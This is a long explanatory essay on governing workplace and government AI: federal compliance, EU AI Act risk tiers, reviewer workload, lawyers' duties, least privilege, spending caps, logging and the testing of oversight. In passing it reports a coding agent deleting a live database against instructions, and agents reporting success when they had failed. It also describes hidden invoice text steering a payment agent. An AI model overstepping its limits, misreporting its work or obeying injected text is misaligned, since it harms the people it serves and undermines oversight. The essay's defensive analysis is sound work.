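When the deadline passed, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The responses in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* range from full compliance to silence. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had withdrawn four others from deployment. The Department of Labor reported one high-impact use, a program that removes personal details from text. NASA also had one and said it had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review. The State Department's entries for two high-impact uses gave no information about an appeal process.

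The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the seven practices, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may well be correct, because an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But they also show that whether the practices apply to a tool depends on how "high-impact" is defined.

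The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories and didn't respond. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and search for their faces in a database.

Classification remained the weak point later in the year. The Small Business Administration (SBA) had identified no high-impact uses by the spring. In September its inspector general concluded that it needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, took a narrow view of what counts as high-impact, advising that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably does not, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path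 for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported in August.

The European Commission asks whether an AI tool's output materially influences a decision, while the test in the American memorandum is whether the output is a principal basis for it. In the Commission's examples, a tool that only flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk, even though a human investigates every flag, because the flag can delay or threaten a payment. The European test seems better suited to addressing automation bias, since a reviewer who defers to a "supporting" score relies on it more than the agency's paperwork indicates.

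Staffing is a harder obstacle than classification. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported in October that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture had reached that conclusion. Agencies can comply with most of the seven practices by producing documents, but reviewing cases takes staff time every day.

### Sorting a benefits office's work into tiers

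Few advocates of human review want the same review for every use of AI. The AI Act and M-25-21 both call for oversight in proportion to risk. An organization can do this by assigning each use to a risk tier based on how badly a mistake could hurt someone (consequence), whether the organization could correct it (reversibility), and how many cases the system handles (volume). High volume makes review expensive, but it also lets one repeated error affect a thousand people before anyone complains.

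A hypothetical European office has 30 case handlers who decide 600 applications for housing benefit a week. It has bought software that summarizes interviews, drafts letters and scores each applicant's eligibility. The office could assign the work as follows. The times are illustrative, since neither the Act nor the memorandum sets any.

| Task and tier | Why it belongs there | Reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Time allowed | Power to refuse |
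|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meeting summary:** low | An omission could mislead a later reader, but the handler was there and can correct it. 600 a week. | The handler who held the interview | The summary beside her own notes and the transcript | 5 minutes, on the same day | She edits or deletes it without giving a reason. |
| **Draft letter:** medium | A wrong appeal date could cost someone the right to appeal. The office can send a correction, perhaps too late. 900 a week. | The handler who made the decision | The letter beside the decision record, with amounts and dates highlighted | 4 minutes | Nothing goes out until she approves it, and she can write her own. |
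| **Eligibility score:** high | A refusal may lead to eviction, which a later payment won't undo. 600 a week. | A handler trained on this system, with a second for refusals | The full application first, then the score, the factors behind it and the system's known weaknesses | 30 minutes | She can overrule the score without a manager's permission, and can have the system paused. |

The first and last rows follow the Commission's examples fairly closely. A summary of a conversation falls outside the high-risk rules if the case handler was present and can check it, while a system that scores eligibility is high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. A letter tool that only puts a handler's decision into words would probably count as low-risk under the Act, but the office puts it in the middle because the letter is the only part of the process the applicant reads.

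In the bottom row, the handler reads the application before she sees the score so that she can compare the score with her own view. Experiments are needed to determine whether this makes reviewers catch more errors.

A mistake in one tier can also affect another. If a summary leaves out the applicant's remark that her rent has gone up, and the scoring system uses the summary, a mistake in the lowest tier has reached the highest. The office should therefore let the scoring system use only summaries that a handler has checked.

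At these times, the reviews take 410 hours a week (50 for summaries, 60 for letters and 300 for scores, before counting the second handler), out of the 1,125 hours that 30 handlers work in a 37.5-hour week. Handlers would have spent much of this time on the applications anyway, but the reviews still limit how much time the software can save. A manager could recover 270 hours a week, or about seven full-time posts, by cutting the review of each score from 30 minutes to three. The office could still say that a human makes every decision, but the handler would hardly have time to open the application.

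### The managers above the reviewer

A reviewer sees one case at a time. She may overrule a low score for a taxi driver without knowing that colleagues overruled similar scores for two cleaners and a waiter. Only someone who compares the cases will notice that the system handles irregular income badly, so the reviewer needs a manager who collects the overrides and can act on them.

M-25-21 gives this work to a chief AI officer, who tracks high-impact uses and sets up the process for judging them. It also requires larger agencies to have a governance board chaired by the agency's deputy head, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair and members from offices such as IT, budget, legal, privacy and civil rights. The official who accepts a system's risk should be at "the lowest appropriate level" and preferably also answer for the results of the program that uses it.

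The housing office could manage with less. A handler would overrule individual scores and report anything odd to her team leader. If two handlers reported the same fault, or handlers overrode more than one in ten scores for a week, the team leader would have to tell the office's AI lead, who could suspend the score that day. A small board would then hear from the supplier and from someone who doesn't run the program before deciding whether to bring the score back. The handlers need to know this route in advance, because a handler who has to find out whom to call will probably approve the next case before reporting the problem.

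Appointing a chief AI officer doesn't guarantee effective oversight. Langevin found that some federal chief AI officers are career officials with their own staff and technical expertise, while others hold the post on an acting basis or alongside unrelated jobs. Some of the difference in agencies' compliance therefore comes from their resources. The role also has a conflict of interest, because the memorandum makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting the adoption of AI but also lets them waive safeguards. Publishing the waivers partly addresses this, and some agencies have tightened the standard for granting them on their own initiative. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

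### How lawyers carry the duty

Professions had accountable reviewers long before AI. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it, whoever wrote the draft. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies this principle to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and can't do, but they don't have to become experts in the technology. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on short contracts may need to check its work less on similar contracts than on case law research. She may never let the tool make a judgment that calls for a lawyer.

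The opinion also requires partners, as managers, to set clear policies on the use of generative AI and make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff are trained and comply. Before anyone enters confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, the client must give informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. If AI cuts a job to fifteen minutes, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for those minutes and for the time spent checking the result, but not for the hours saved. This removes one temptation to misreport the work, but it also means that clients pay for careful checking and may question the charge.

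The association's opinions are advisory, because the states regulate lawyers. State bars, including those of North Carolina and Texas, later issued their own, and judges have enforced the underlying duty. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, three lawyers signed a filing in which eight of the nine cited cases didn't exist. One of them had gotten the citations from his firm's own AI tool. In February 2025 the judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge fined the other two $1,000 each for signing the filing without checking it.

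In July 2025, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers, including a senior partner who hadn't reviewed the filing, over invented citations. The judge did not sanction their firm, which had an AI policy and had warned its lawyers about the danger. England's High Court placed more responsibility on managers in June 2025, when it called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures against false citations.

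These penalties seem fair because the lawyers were in control. Any of them could have looked up the cases in a few minutes, and nobody could have made them sign. Many employees who review AI output have much less freedom.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought a valve had closed. The light showed only that the command to close had been sent, and the valve was stuck open. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

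The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a more recent and less clear case. An Uber test car hit her while it was driving itself. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone, so she bore real responsibility. But Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off when Uber's own system was driving, and had earlier cut the crew from two people to one. US investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and the company's weak supervision of its drivers as a contributing factor. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

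A benefits handler who has three minutes to review each score is in a similar position. If she approves a wrongful refusal, her name is on the file, and the office can say that a trained human made the decision. The supplier can say that the instructions required her to check. The record doesn't show that her manager cut the review time. An organization may even prefer this arrangement, because a reviewer is cheaper than a better system and easier to replace. The legal scholar Ben Green goes further, arguing that requirements for human oversight can legitimize flawed government software.

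The AI Act offers only partial protection. It mentions automation bias in Article 14, which binds the supplier, but not in Article 26, which binds the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the resulting division of responsibility as asymmetric. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer controls much of what makes people defer to a machine, such as quotas that limit the time for each case, interruptions, and how a manager reacts when somebody disagrees with the score.

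Defenders of human review mostly accept that this happens, but reply that it is an argument against nominal reviewers. They hold that the role must come with authority and training, which is also the natural reading of Article 26. The handler needs to know where the system fails, have time to check, and be able to say no without hurting her own performance figures. An office can record the caseload and the time allowed beside each decision, so that anyone investigating a wrongful refusal can see the conditions under which she signed it.

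The reply is convincing on grounds of fairness, but accepting it makes human review much more expensive. An office that can't pay for 30 minutes per score could buy a simpler tool, use the score only to decide which applications to read first (which the Commission would still treat as high-risk), or do without the score. M-25-21 similarly requires federal agencies to stop a high-impact use that lacks suitable oversight, unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver. A shortage of reviewers at the Department of Agriculture would then be a reason to run fewer high-impact systems.

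## The case for technical limits and records

Security engineers favor technical limits mainly because such limits work without anyone's memory, goodwill or attention. A payment system that blocks transfers above $500 without a second signature will block them whether the clerk isn't paying attention, has forgotten the staff policy, never read it, or means to steal. Security engineers also want records, because some mistakes get past every limit and an organization can only correct the ones it can trace.

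In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of least privilege, under which each program and user gets only the access the job requires. They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and the principle does this without anyone having to know the cause in advance. This suits AI agents well, because an employer may never find out why an agent did something harmful. Read-only access stops an agent from deleting signed originals, whether it has misread a request or training has given it an odd goal.

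A spending limit is more reliable when the payment system enforces it than when it is only in an AI agent's instructions. Telling an agent "never pay more than $500" is still a written rule, like one given to an employee. The agent will usually comply, but it can misread the rule, and hidden text in a fraudulent invoice can lead it to make an exception. If the payment system checks the amount, the limit applies regardless of what the agent has read. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as treating the model as untrusted and engineering trustworthiness into whatever surrounds it.

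### What each control stops, and what gets past it

An organization first needs an inventory of its AI systems, because it can't limit systems it doesn't know about. A useful inventory lists each system's owner, supplier, approved uses, the data it can reach and the actions it can take. It also lets outsiders check what AI the organization uses, as reporters did with NASA's inventory. But an inventory doesn't restrict any system by itself, and it tends to miss personal accounts and AI features added by updates to existing software.

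Company sign-in means staff open AI tools with their work accounts. The firm can then require a second proof of identity, tell one employee's requests from another's, and end an employee's access to every tool on the day they leave. Company sign-in doesn't help much against an intruder who takes over an account, because the intruder gets whatever access the account's owner had.

An organization can enforce its policy's clause on approved products with a list of allowed tools, so that company laptops open the licensed chatbot and block the others. An employee may reach her work account and her private one at the same web address, so the block has to check which account she is using as well as the address. The block does not cover her personal phone.

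Data loss prevention filters inspect what staff paste or upload before it leaves the firm. They look for patterns such as card numbers, for confidentiality labels, and for text that matches protected files. A claims handler can accidentally get past all three checks by describing a claimant as "the bus driver in Leeds who lost a foot in March".

Filters also raise false alarms. Suppose the insurer's staff send 2,000 requests a day and 20 of them contain client data that shouldn't leave the company. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest will stop 18 leaks and interrupt harmless work about 59 times. About three-quarters of its warnings will be wrong, and staff may well start clicking through them. The insurer would probably do better to block passport numbers and only warn about names.

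Least privilege matters more once an AI tool can search the firm's files. Staff can often open far more folders than anyone intended, which did little harm while nobody browsed them. A search assistant that works with the employee's own access may turn up a colleague's salary in answer to an innocent question. Tighter permissions fix this, but the work is tedious, and broad access granted to get a pilot running tends to stay in place. Least privilege also can't prevent harm within the permitted task, such as when an agent allowed to pay small invoices pays the wrong ones.

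Spending caps and rate limits restrict how much can go wrong before somebody notices. They work well against an agent stuck repeating one action, but poorly against slow losses that stay under the cap.

A separate test environment is a copy of the system in which an agent can do no real damage. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive then promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically. That separation would have been a technical limit, which doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Tests in a separate environment still miss problems that only appear with real data or at full volume.

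A firm can make some actions easy to undo. It can keep deleted files in a bin for 30 days, for example, or hold outgoing payments until late afternoon. These delays help only if someone uses the time to check for mistakes. Other actions, such as sending a passport scan to a stranger's server, cannot be undone.

The shut-off should work by revoking the agent's credentials for the systems it uses, because a message telling the agent to stop relies on the agent, which may be malfunctioning. Someone on every shift needs the authority to revoke the credentials and a plan for half-finished jobs.

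Even together, these controls would not have stopped the broker's invented flood limit. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) makes the same point about *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which a lawyer filed court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A data filter had nothing to catch, because nothing sensitive left the firm. Technical limits govern where data goes and what a system can do, but someone still has to check whether the answer is true.

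### A model of what the controls are worth

Most use of personal AI accounts happens outside company logs, so how well these controls work on them is hard to measure. Bello and Hastings instead reviewed 24 studies and six framework documents and built a five-level maturity model for firms whose staff use their own ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude accounts for work.

The model includes seven families of technical control. One maps where sensitive data is stored and where it moves. Data filters inspect data leaving the organization, and web gateways block particular sites. Cloud access brokers monitor traffic between staff and online services, while another set of tools checks those services for risky settings and unmanaged AI plug-ins. The last two families manage who can access which data, one in general and the other specifically in the cloud.

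The central figure is what Bello and Hastings call the Framework Gap Index, the share of risk coverage that a firm can't enforce. Existing frameworks such as NIST's cover a little over 90% of the listed risks on paper, by their assessment. But those frameworks assume that the organization owns the AI system, so Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of the coverage survives when the employee owns the account. That gives a starting gap of 1 − (0.25 × 0.92), or 0.77. Technical controls then close up to 90% of it, in proportion to how many families the firm has:

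gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × active families ÷ 7)

For a firm with three families, this gives 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × 3/7), or about 0.47.

| Level | Technical controls | Families active | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | None, only a ban | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | Limited scanning for sensitive data | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | Adds data filters and web gateways | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
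| 4. Integrated | Adds cloud access brokers, checks on settings, and identity and access management | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimized | Adds management of cloud permissions, with continuous monitoring | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

Bello and Hastings find the largest improvements at Level 3, which adds controls on data, and Level 4, which adds controls on identity and cloud access. This finding is less informative than it sounds because the index weights all seven families of controls equally, counting a data filter as much as a web gateway. Each family closes the gap by about 0.10, so the largest improvements simply occur where a firm adds two or three families at once. Bello and Hastings do weight the families differently when they estimate leakage, detection time and exposure to attack. Those estimates feed a composite score that rises from 1.3 to 4.3 on a five-point scale, but these weights also rest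 partly on assumptions.

The result for bans also follows from how the levels are defined. Level 1 is a ban with no technical control, so it leaves the gap at its starting value. A ban enforced with web gateways would score better.

Bello and Hastings acknowledge most of this. They call the model "directional" and say that they chose its parameters without measuring them. When they varied the surviving share of coverage from 15% to 40%, the starting gap ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, and the gap still fell at every level, as the formula guarantees. The ladder is a reasonable checklist that a security manager could use to argue for a budget, but it gives no grounds for expecting a Level 4 firm to have a quarter as many leaks as a Level 1 firm.

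Bosch and colleagues object to rating organizations on any single scale of levels. After interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defense, they gave up a five-level model that two of them had published the year before. They now rate organizations on eight dimensions, and a higher rating isn't necessarily better. Their hypothesis, which they haven't yet tested, is that safeguards should match the authority an organization gives its AI, because too few are dangerous and too many create pointless friction. On this view, an insurer whose chatbot only drafts letters can stay fairly low on most dimensions, but it needs strict controls around any agent that can spend its money.

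### An agent that pays 400 invoices a day

Suppose an agent handles the 400 invoices that the insurer's accounts department receives on a normal day. The department sorts the agent's actions by how much a mistake would cost and whether anyone could reverse it.

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice, match it to the order, prepare the entry | Runs freely | No money moves, and a clerk can redo it. |
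| Pay up to $500 to a payee on file | Runs, with a full log entry. The payment waits until 4 p.m. | The sum is small, the payee is known, and staff can cancel before it leaves. |
| Pay a new payee, or pay more than $500 | A person approves first | The payee may not exist, and the firm may not get a large payment back. |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Barred | Fraudsters often pose as a supplier with a new account. A clerk phones the supplier on the number already on file. |

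Access permissions prevent the agent from changing bank details. Its account can read that field but can't write to it. The agent also can't edit its own limits or log.

If 6% of 400 daily invoices trigger human approval, a person reviews 24 a day. At five minutes each, that takes two hours, whereas checking all 400 would take 33 hours and require more than four full-time clerks. The arrangement therefore appeals to anyone who accepts the case for human review but can't pay for it everywhere.

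The other 376 payments go out unread. At $500 each, they could cost the insurer $188,000 in a day. If the average is $120, a normal day comes to about $45,000, so a daily cap of $60,000 would rarely interfere with normal payments and would cut the worst case by two-thirds.

The rules also have to close each other's gaps. A fraudster who knows the threshold can split a $1,900 bill into four of $475, so the system should add up each payee's invoices over the day before it applies the $500 limit. The ban on changing bank details does little unless new payees also need approval. Without that approval, an agent deceived by a fake email could set the supplier up again under a slightly different name, with the fraudster's account.

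The 6% figure will change over time. In a month when the insurer takes on many new suppliers, it might reach 15%, which would mean 60 approvals and five hours of work a day. The approver may then develop approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with approving many actions. The department could respond by raising the threshold for suppliers with a long clean history. A quarter's records, which would cover about 1,500 of the approver's decisions, would help it decide. If she refused no requests between $500 and $800, the threshold may be too low, or she may have stopped reading the requests before approving them.

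### What a useful log entry holds

A log entry should let somebody who wasn't there work out what happened and undo it. For one payment by the invoice agent, that means recording:

- the time, and a number that links the payment to the other steps of the same job
- the agent, the version of the model behind it, and the person or schedule that started the job
- the invoice exactly as it arrived, including any text that a human reader wouldn't see
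- the payee, account and amount that the payment system actually processed
- the rule that let the payment through, or the approver's name, what she had on her screen and how long she took
- the payment reference and the deadline for canceling it

The record should include the model version because a supplier's update can suddenly change how an agent behaves. The payee and amount should come from the payment system. An agent's own summary of its work is worth keeping. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can report success when they have failed, so an investigator shouldn't treat the summary as proof of what happened.

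Many detailed logs fail this test. If a log records every word the agent generated but omits the number of the account it paid, it is nearly useless to the clerk who has to recover the money.

### From a report to a fix

A supplier's bookkeeper phones to say that the insurer has paid a $430 bill twice. The clerk who takes the call needs one place to report it, without first having to decide whether the AI was at fault. The person on duty sees that money is leaving and that the fault may still be active, so she suspends the agent's power to pay before anyone knows the cause, but lets it keep reading and preparing invoices.

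She then copies the logs, searches them for the same pattern and finds 11 more double payments, worth about $3,900. Each bill had come by both email and post. The scanner had misread a character in the invoice number on each paper copy, so the agent had treated the two copies as separate bills.

The department sets the payment system to hold any invoice that matches an earlier one in payee and amount within 60 days, rather than giving the agent another instruction to watch for duplicates. Before switching the check on, the team tests it on last month's invoices in the test environment. It catches all 12 duplicates but also holds 70 genuine monthly bills, so the team adds the invoice date to the match. The agent gets its payment rights back, with a lower daily cap for the first week. The department also recovers the money, records the incident in a register with a named owner, and checks after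 a month whether the fix is still working.

The General Data Protection Regulation also sets a deadline for reporting incidents that involve personal data. An organization must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Few firms can establish the full facts in three days, so it helps if the log already shows whose data the system handled.

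### The theft from Binance

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies it. Binance published its own account on November 3. The attackers had spent five months getting into employees' computers, in one case through a fake job interview (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). On October 20 they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them take over the computers of two more engineers.

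This was plainly abuse by outsiders, whom no staff policy could bind. It is weaker evidence of AI's power than the sum suggests. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, described the other steps as classic ones. They included an overly broad permission, and he said, "None of it required a model." Segal saw the victim's having the AI as the new element.

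Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, has also said the theft might be connected with excessive access rights that the company granted while rolling out internal AI tools, according to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026). In late November, investigators still hadn't determined the technical cause. Binance is now limiting access to what each job needs, setting up isolated environments for company devices, and bringing in three outside firms for audits, as EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reported. If He Yi is right, Binance had loosened an old safeguard, least privilege, to adopt AI faster before the attack.

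The Binance theft also bears on shut-off and logs. Constantin reports that the thieves emptied the first five wallets of one currency within four minutes. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the following day, lists sensible containment steps, including halting deposits and withdrawals and revoking the affected authorization. But a person watching a screen can do little in four minutes, which supports automatic caps on large transfers. Greig reports that the attackers also destroyed traces as they went. Logs are safer if each entry goes immediately to a separate system that the logged computers can't alter. Binance first traced the theft to a single engineer's laptop and then found "additional points of breach", so an incident team shouldn't stop at the first plausible cause.

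Segal's most practical suggestion is that every firm promise in advance not to punish employees who report that a job interview may have been a trap. To make such a report, an employee has to admit to job hunting on a company laptop. Segal had no information that anyone at Binance had kept quiet for this reason. Binance seems to have taken a more punitive approach. After the theft, it ran a simulated attack on its own staff, and InternetUA reports that the seven who failed got serious warnings and were told that a second failure could lead to dismissal. Failing a test isn't the same as reporting a mistake, but an anxious employee may not trust the company to treat them differently.

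### Limits and the phone in the employee's pocket

Critics say technical limits push staff onto personal devices. An employee whose laptop blocks a chatbot can photograph the screen and ask the chatbot on her phone. The firm then can't see how she uses the chatbot or what data she gives it.

In May 2026 the bank holding company CB Financial Services disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that an employee had used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unapproved AI application. Bello and Hastings recount that the bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to data. A block on the bank's network would not have stopped an upload from a private device. Tighter access might have prevented it, because an employee can't easily copy a customer list that she can't open or export.

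The security profession's other reply is to give staff an approved tool that does the job at least as well, and to link directly to it from the page that announces a block. Bello and Hastings agree with Lowe that bans can lead staff to hide their AI use, but the formula in their model covers only the technical controls. The gap of 0.08 at the top level therefore doesn't account for staff who respond to the filters by using their phones.

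The objection is strong for chatbots, which employees can use on their own phones, but much weaker for agents. The invoice agent is useful because it can reach the payment system, and an employee can't reproduce that access on her phone unless the insurer has given out the credentials. Technical limits therefore work best on the systems that can do the most direct damage.

### Logging as surveillance

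A complete record of what staff type into a chatbot can reveal an illness, a grievance against a manager or a plan to leave. An employer may also be tempted to use a record kept for security to judge who is working hard by counting prompts.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar issue after a Romanian company read private messages that an engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, had sent from a work account, and then dismissed him. In 2017 the court held that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. It told national courts to ask whether the employer had given notice in advance, how far the monitoring went, what justified it, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. In Germany, an employer with a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance.

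Defenders of logging reply that a firm can keep detailed records of what its systems do and far fewer records of what its people say. Apart from approvals, the invoice agent's log contains almost nothing about employees. For the chatbot, the insurer could record who used which tool and when, and keep the text only if a filter blocked the request or the answer went into a client's file. Two members of the security team would have to agree before anyone read the text, line managers would have no access to it, and the insurer would delete it after a fixed time.

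If a client complains in March about advice from January, and the handler never filed the chatbot's answer, nobody can reconstruct it. The insurer should probably accept that gap in its records for ordinary chats. Staff who think their manager reads every prompt have one more reason to use chatbots on their own phones, so trying to record everything could leave the insurer knowing less about how they use AI.

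The hardest log entry to decide on is how long an approver takes. Like a record of caseload, it protects the benefits handler when a bad payment goes through, but it also lets a manager rank her against faster colleagues. An employer that wants the protection has to rule out the ranking in writing before it starts timing approvals.

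## The case for testing oversight before relying on it

A log can record that a reviewer approved a payment after four minutes, but her employer can't tell from it whether she would have noticed a mistake. Some critics of current practice therefore think an organization shouldn't count a human check as a safety measure until someone has shown that it works. They worry that an untested reviewer makes everyone else less careful. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly warns that adding a person to a decision process doesn't by itself improve outcomes.

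### Green's objections to oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other official papers from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that the reviewer must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh all relevant information.

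Green first objects that research gives little reason to expect human oversight to work. People tend to follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones, explanations can make them trust a wrong answer more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

The second objection is that officials who trust human oversight will adopt systems they should have rejected. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, in sentencing. The court knew the program could be wrong or biased, and relied on judges' discretion to correct for this. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if judges aren't allowed to let it change a sentence, and that if they are, all the court's concerns still apply.

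Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who operate a system. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people operating it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so a careful officer would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because they chose the system.

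Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm in two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report on whether to use the algorithm at all. Green would rule out some uses, including facial recognition by the police, however accurate the system is. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the algorithm, given the stakes. If the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is reliable, it can mostly run by itself. If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless trials show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

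The report also has to show that the proposed oversight works. Developers would start with cheap experiments on laypeople to find out where people and the algorithm work poorly together, then repeat them with the officials who will do the job. After launch, the agency would keep tracking overrides. In the second stage, the agency would publish the report and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approved it. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

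The housing office from earlier could run such a trial on its eligibility scores. Some handlers would decide a set of old applications with the score and others without it. The office would keep the score only if the first group did better. This is a demanding standard, because the office could drop the score even if handlers in that group had caught some of the software's mistakes.

One drawback of Green's burden of proof is that an agency can keep making poor decisions by hand without proving anything. A private insurer also has no council to approve its plans. But the first stage would work for the insurer almost unchanged, and it seems reasonable wherever a mistake could deprive someone of a home or an operation.

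### What an effective overseer needs

A trial can show that oversight fails without showing why. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to diagnose the failure. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer can do this if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what happens. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does a veto that her managers always ignore.
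- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognize the risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her mind on the job. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can work so dull that any normal person would drift off.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and no other interest gets in the way.

On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. This helps with the problem of blame without control. The handler with only three minutes per score can't learn enough to judge it, so they aren't morally responsible for approving a bad one. Sterz and colleagues warn that the law may define responsibility differently.

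The conditions also help an employer choose a remedy. A clearer screen gives an overseer better information but doesn't reduce exhaustion. Some remedies have mixed effects. A reviewer who must explain her decisions may take more care, but if she has to file a report only when she overrules the system, she may accept a bad score to avoid the paperwork. The housing office could reduce this incentive by also asking for reasons on a random sample of approvals.

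Article 14 of the AI Act covers much of the first three conditions. It barely addresses intentions, since the law deals mainly with what people do, and it mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. A handler may understand a score of 62 without knowing that the software used last year's income.

Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic than Green and call the research on oversight mixed. Green also cites a study of a child welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Oversight can work, then, but an employer can't assume it will. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how much knowledge or power the four conditions require.

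### How overseeing can wear people down

An overseer who meets all four conditions at first may not meet them months later. Mitchell and colleagues, who extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, sum up their paper as "Oversight degrades the overseer." A handler who approves an agent's work has fewer occasions to gather evidence and form a judgment, so she becomes worse at telling when the agent is wrong, and a new colleague who has only ever approved work may never learn how to tell.

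Mitchell and colleagues collect countermeasures from research on automation and the design of computer systems, and add a few of their own. Some deliberately slow the reviewer down. In the best known of these, the reviewer records her own view before she sees the system's, so that its answer doesn't become the starting point for hers. The housing office's handlers already read each application before they see the score, so they would only have to write down a judgment, such as "eligible", and a reason before looking at it. The office could later compare the two judgments. People tend to like such systems less, and the extra step takes time, so it is worth using for eligibility scores but not for meeting summaries.

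Other measures save attention for the decisions that need it. In batch review, the agent completes a unit of work and then shows all the changes together. The insurer's approver could review the day's 24 flagged invoices at three o'clock instead of answering 24 separate requests. She might then notice that three new payees share a bank account, which she could easily miss when reviewing invoices one at a time. Batching only works for actions that can wait, and it becomes dangerous if one button approves all 24 invoices at once.

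Breaks, rotation and shared shifts deal with tiredness directly. Airport security has used them for years, and the EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for security work, notes that people's performance on watching tasks often declines within 30 minutes, and that one study of screeners found a drop after ten minutes when the workload was high. But the doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time. An office that reviews letters should set its own limit rather than copy the 20-minute one, for example by comparing how many errors its staff catch early and late in a session.

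Staff can preserve their skill by regularly doing the underlying task without AI. If the housing office withheld the score on one application in 20, each of its 30 handlers would decide about one a week unaided. The office would lose a little of the time the software saves, but it could keep comparing decisions made with and without the score.

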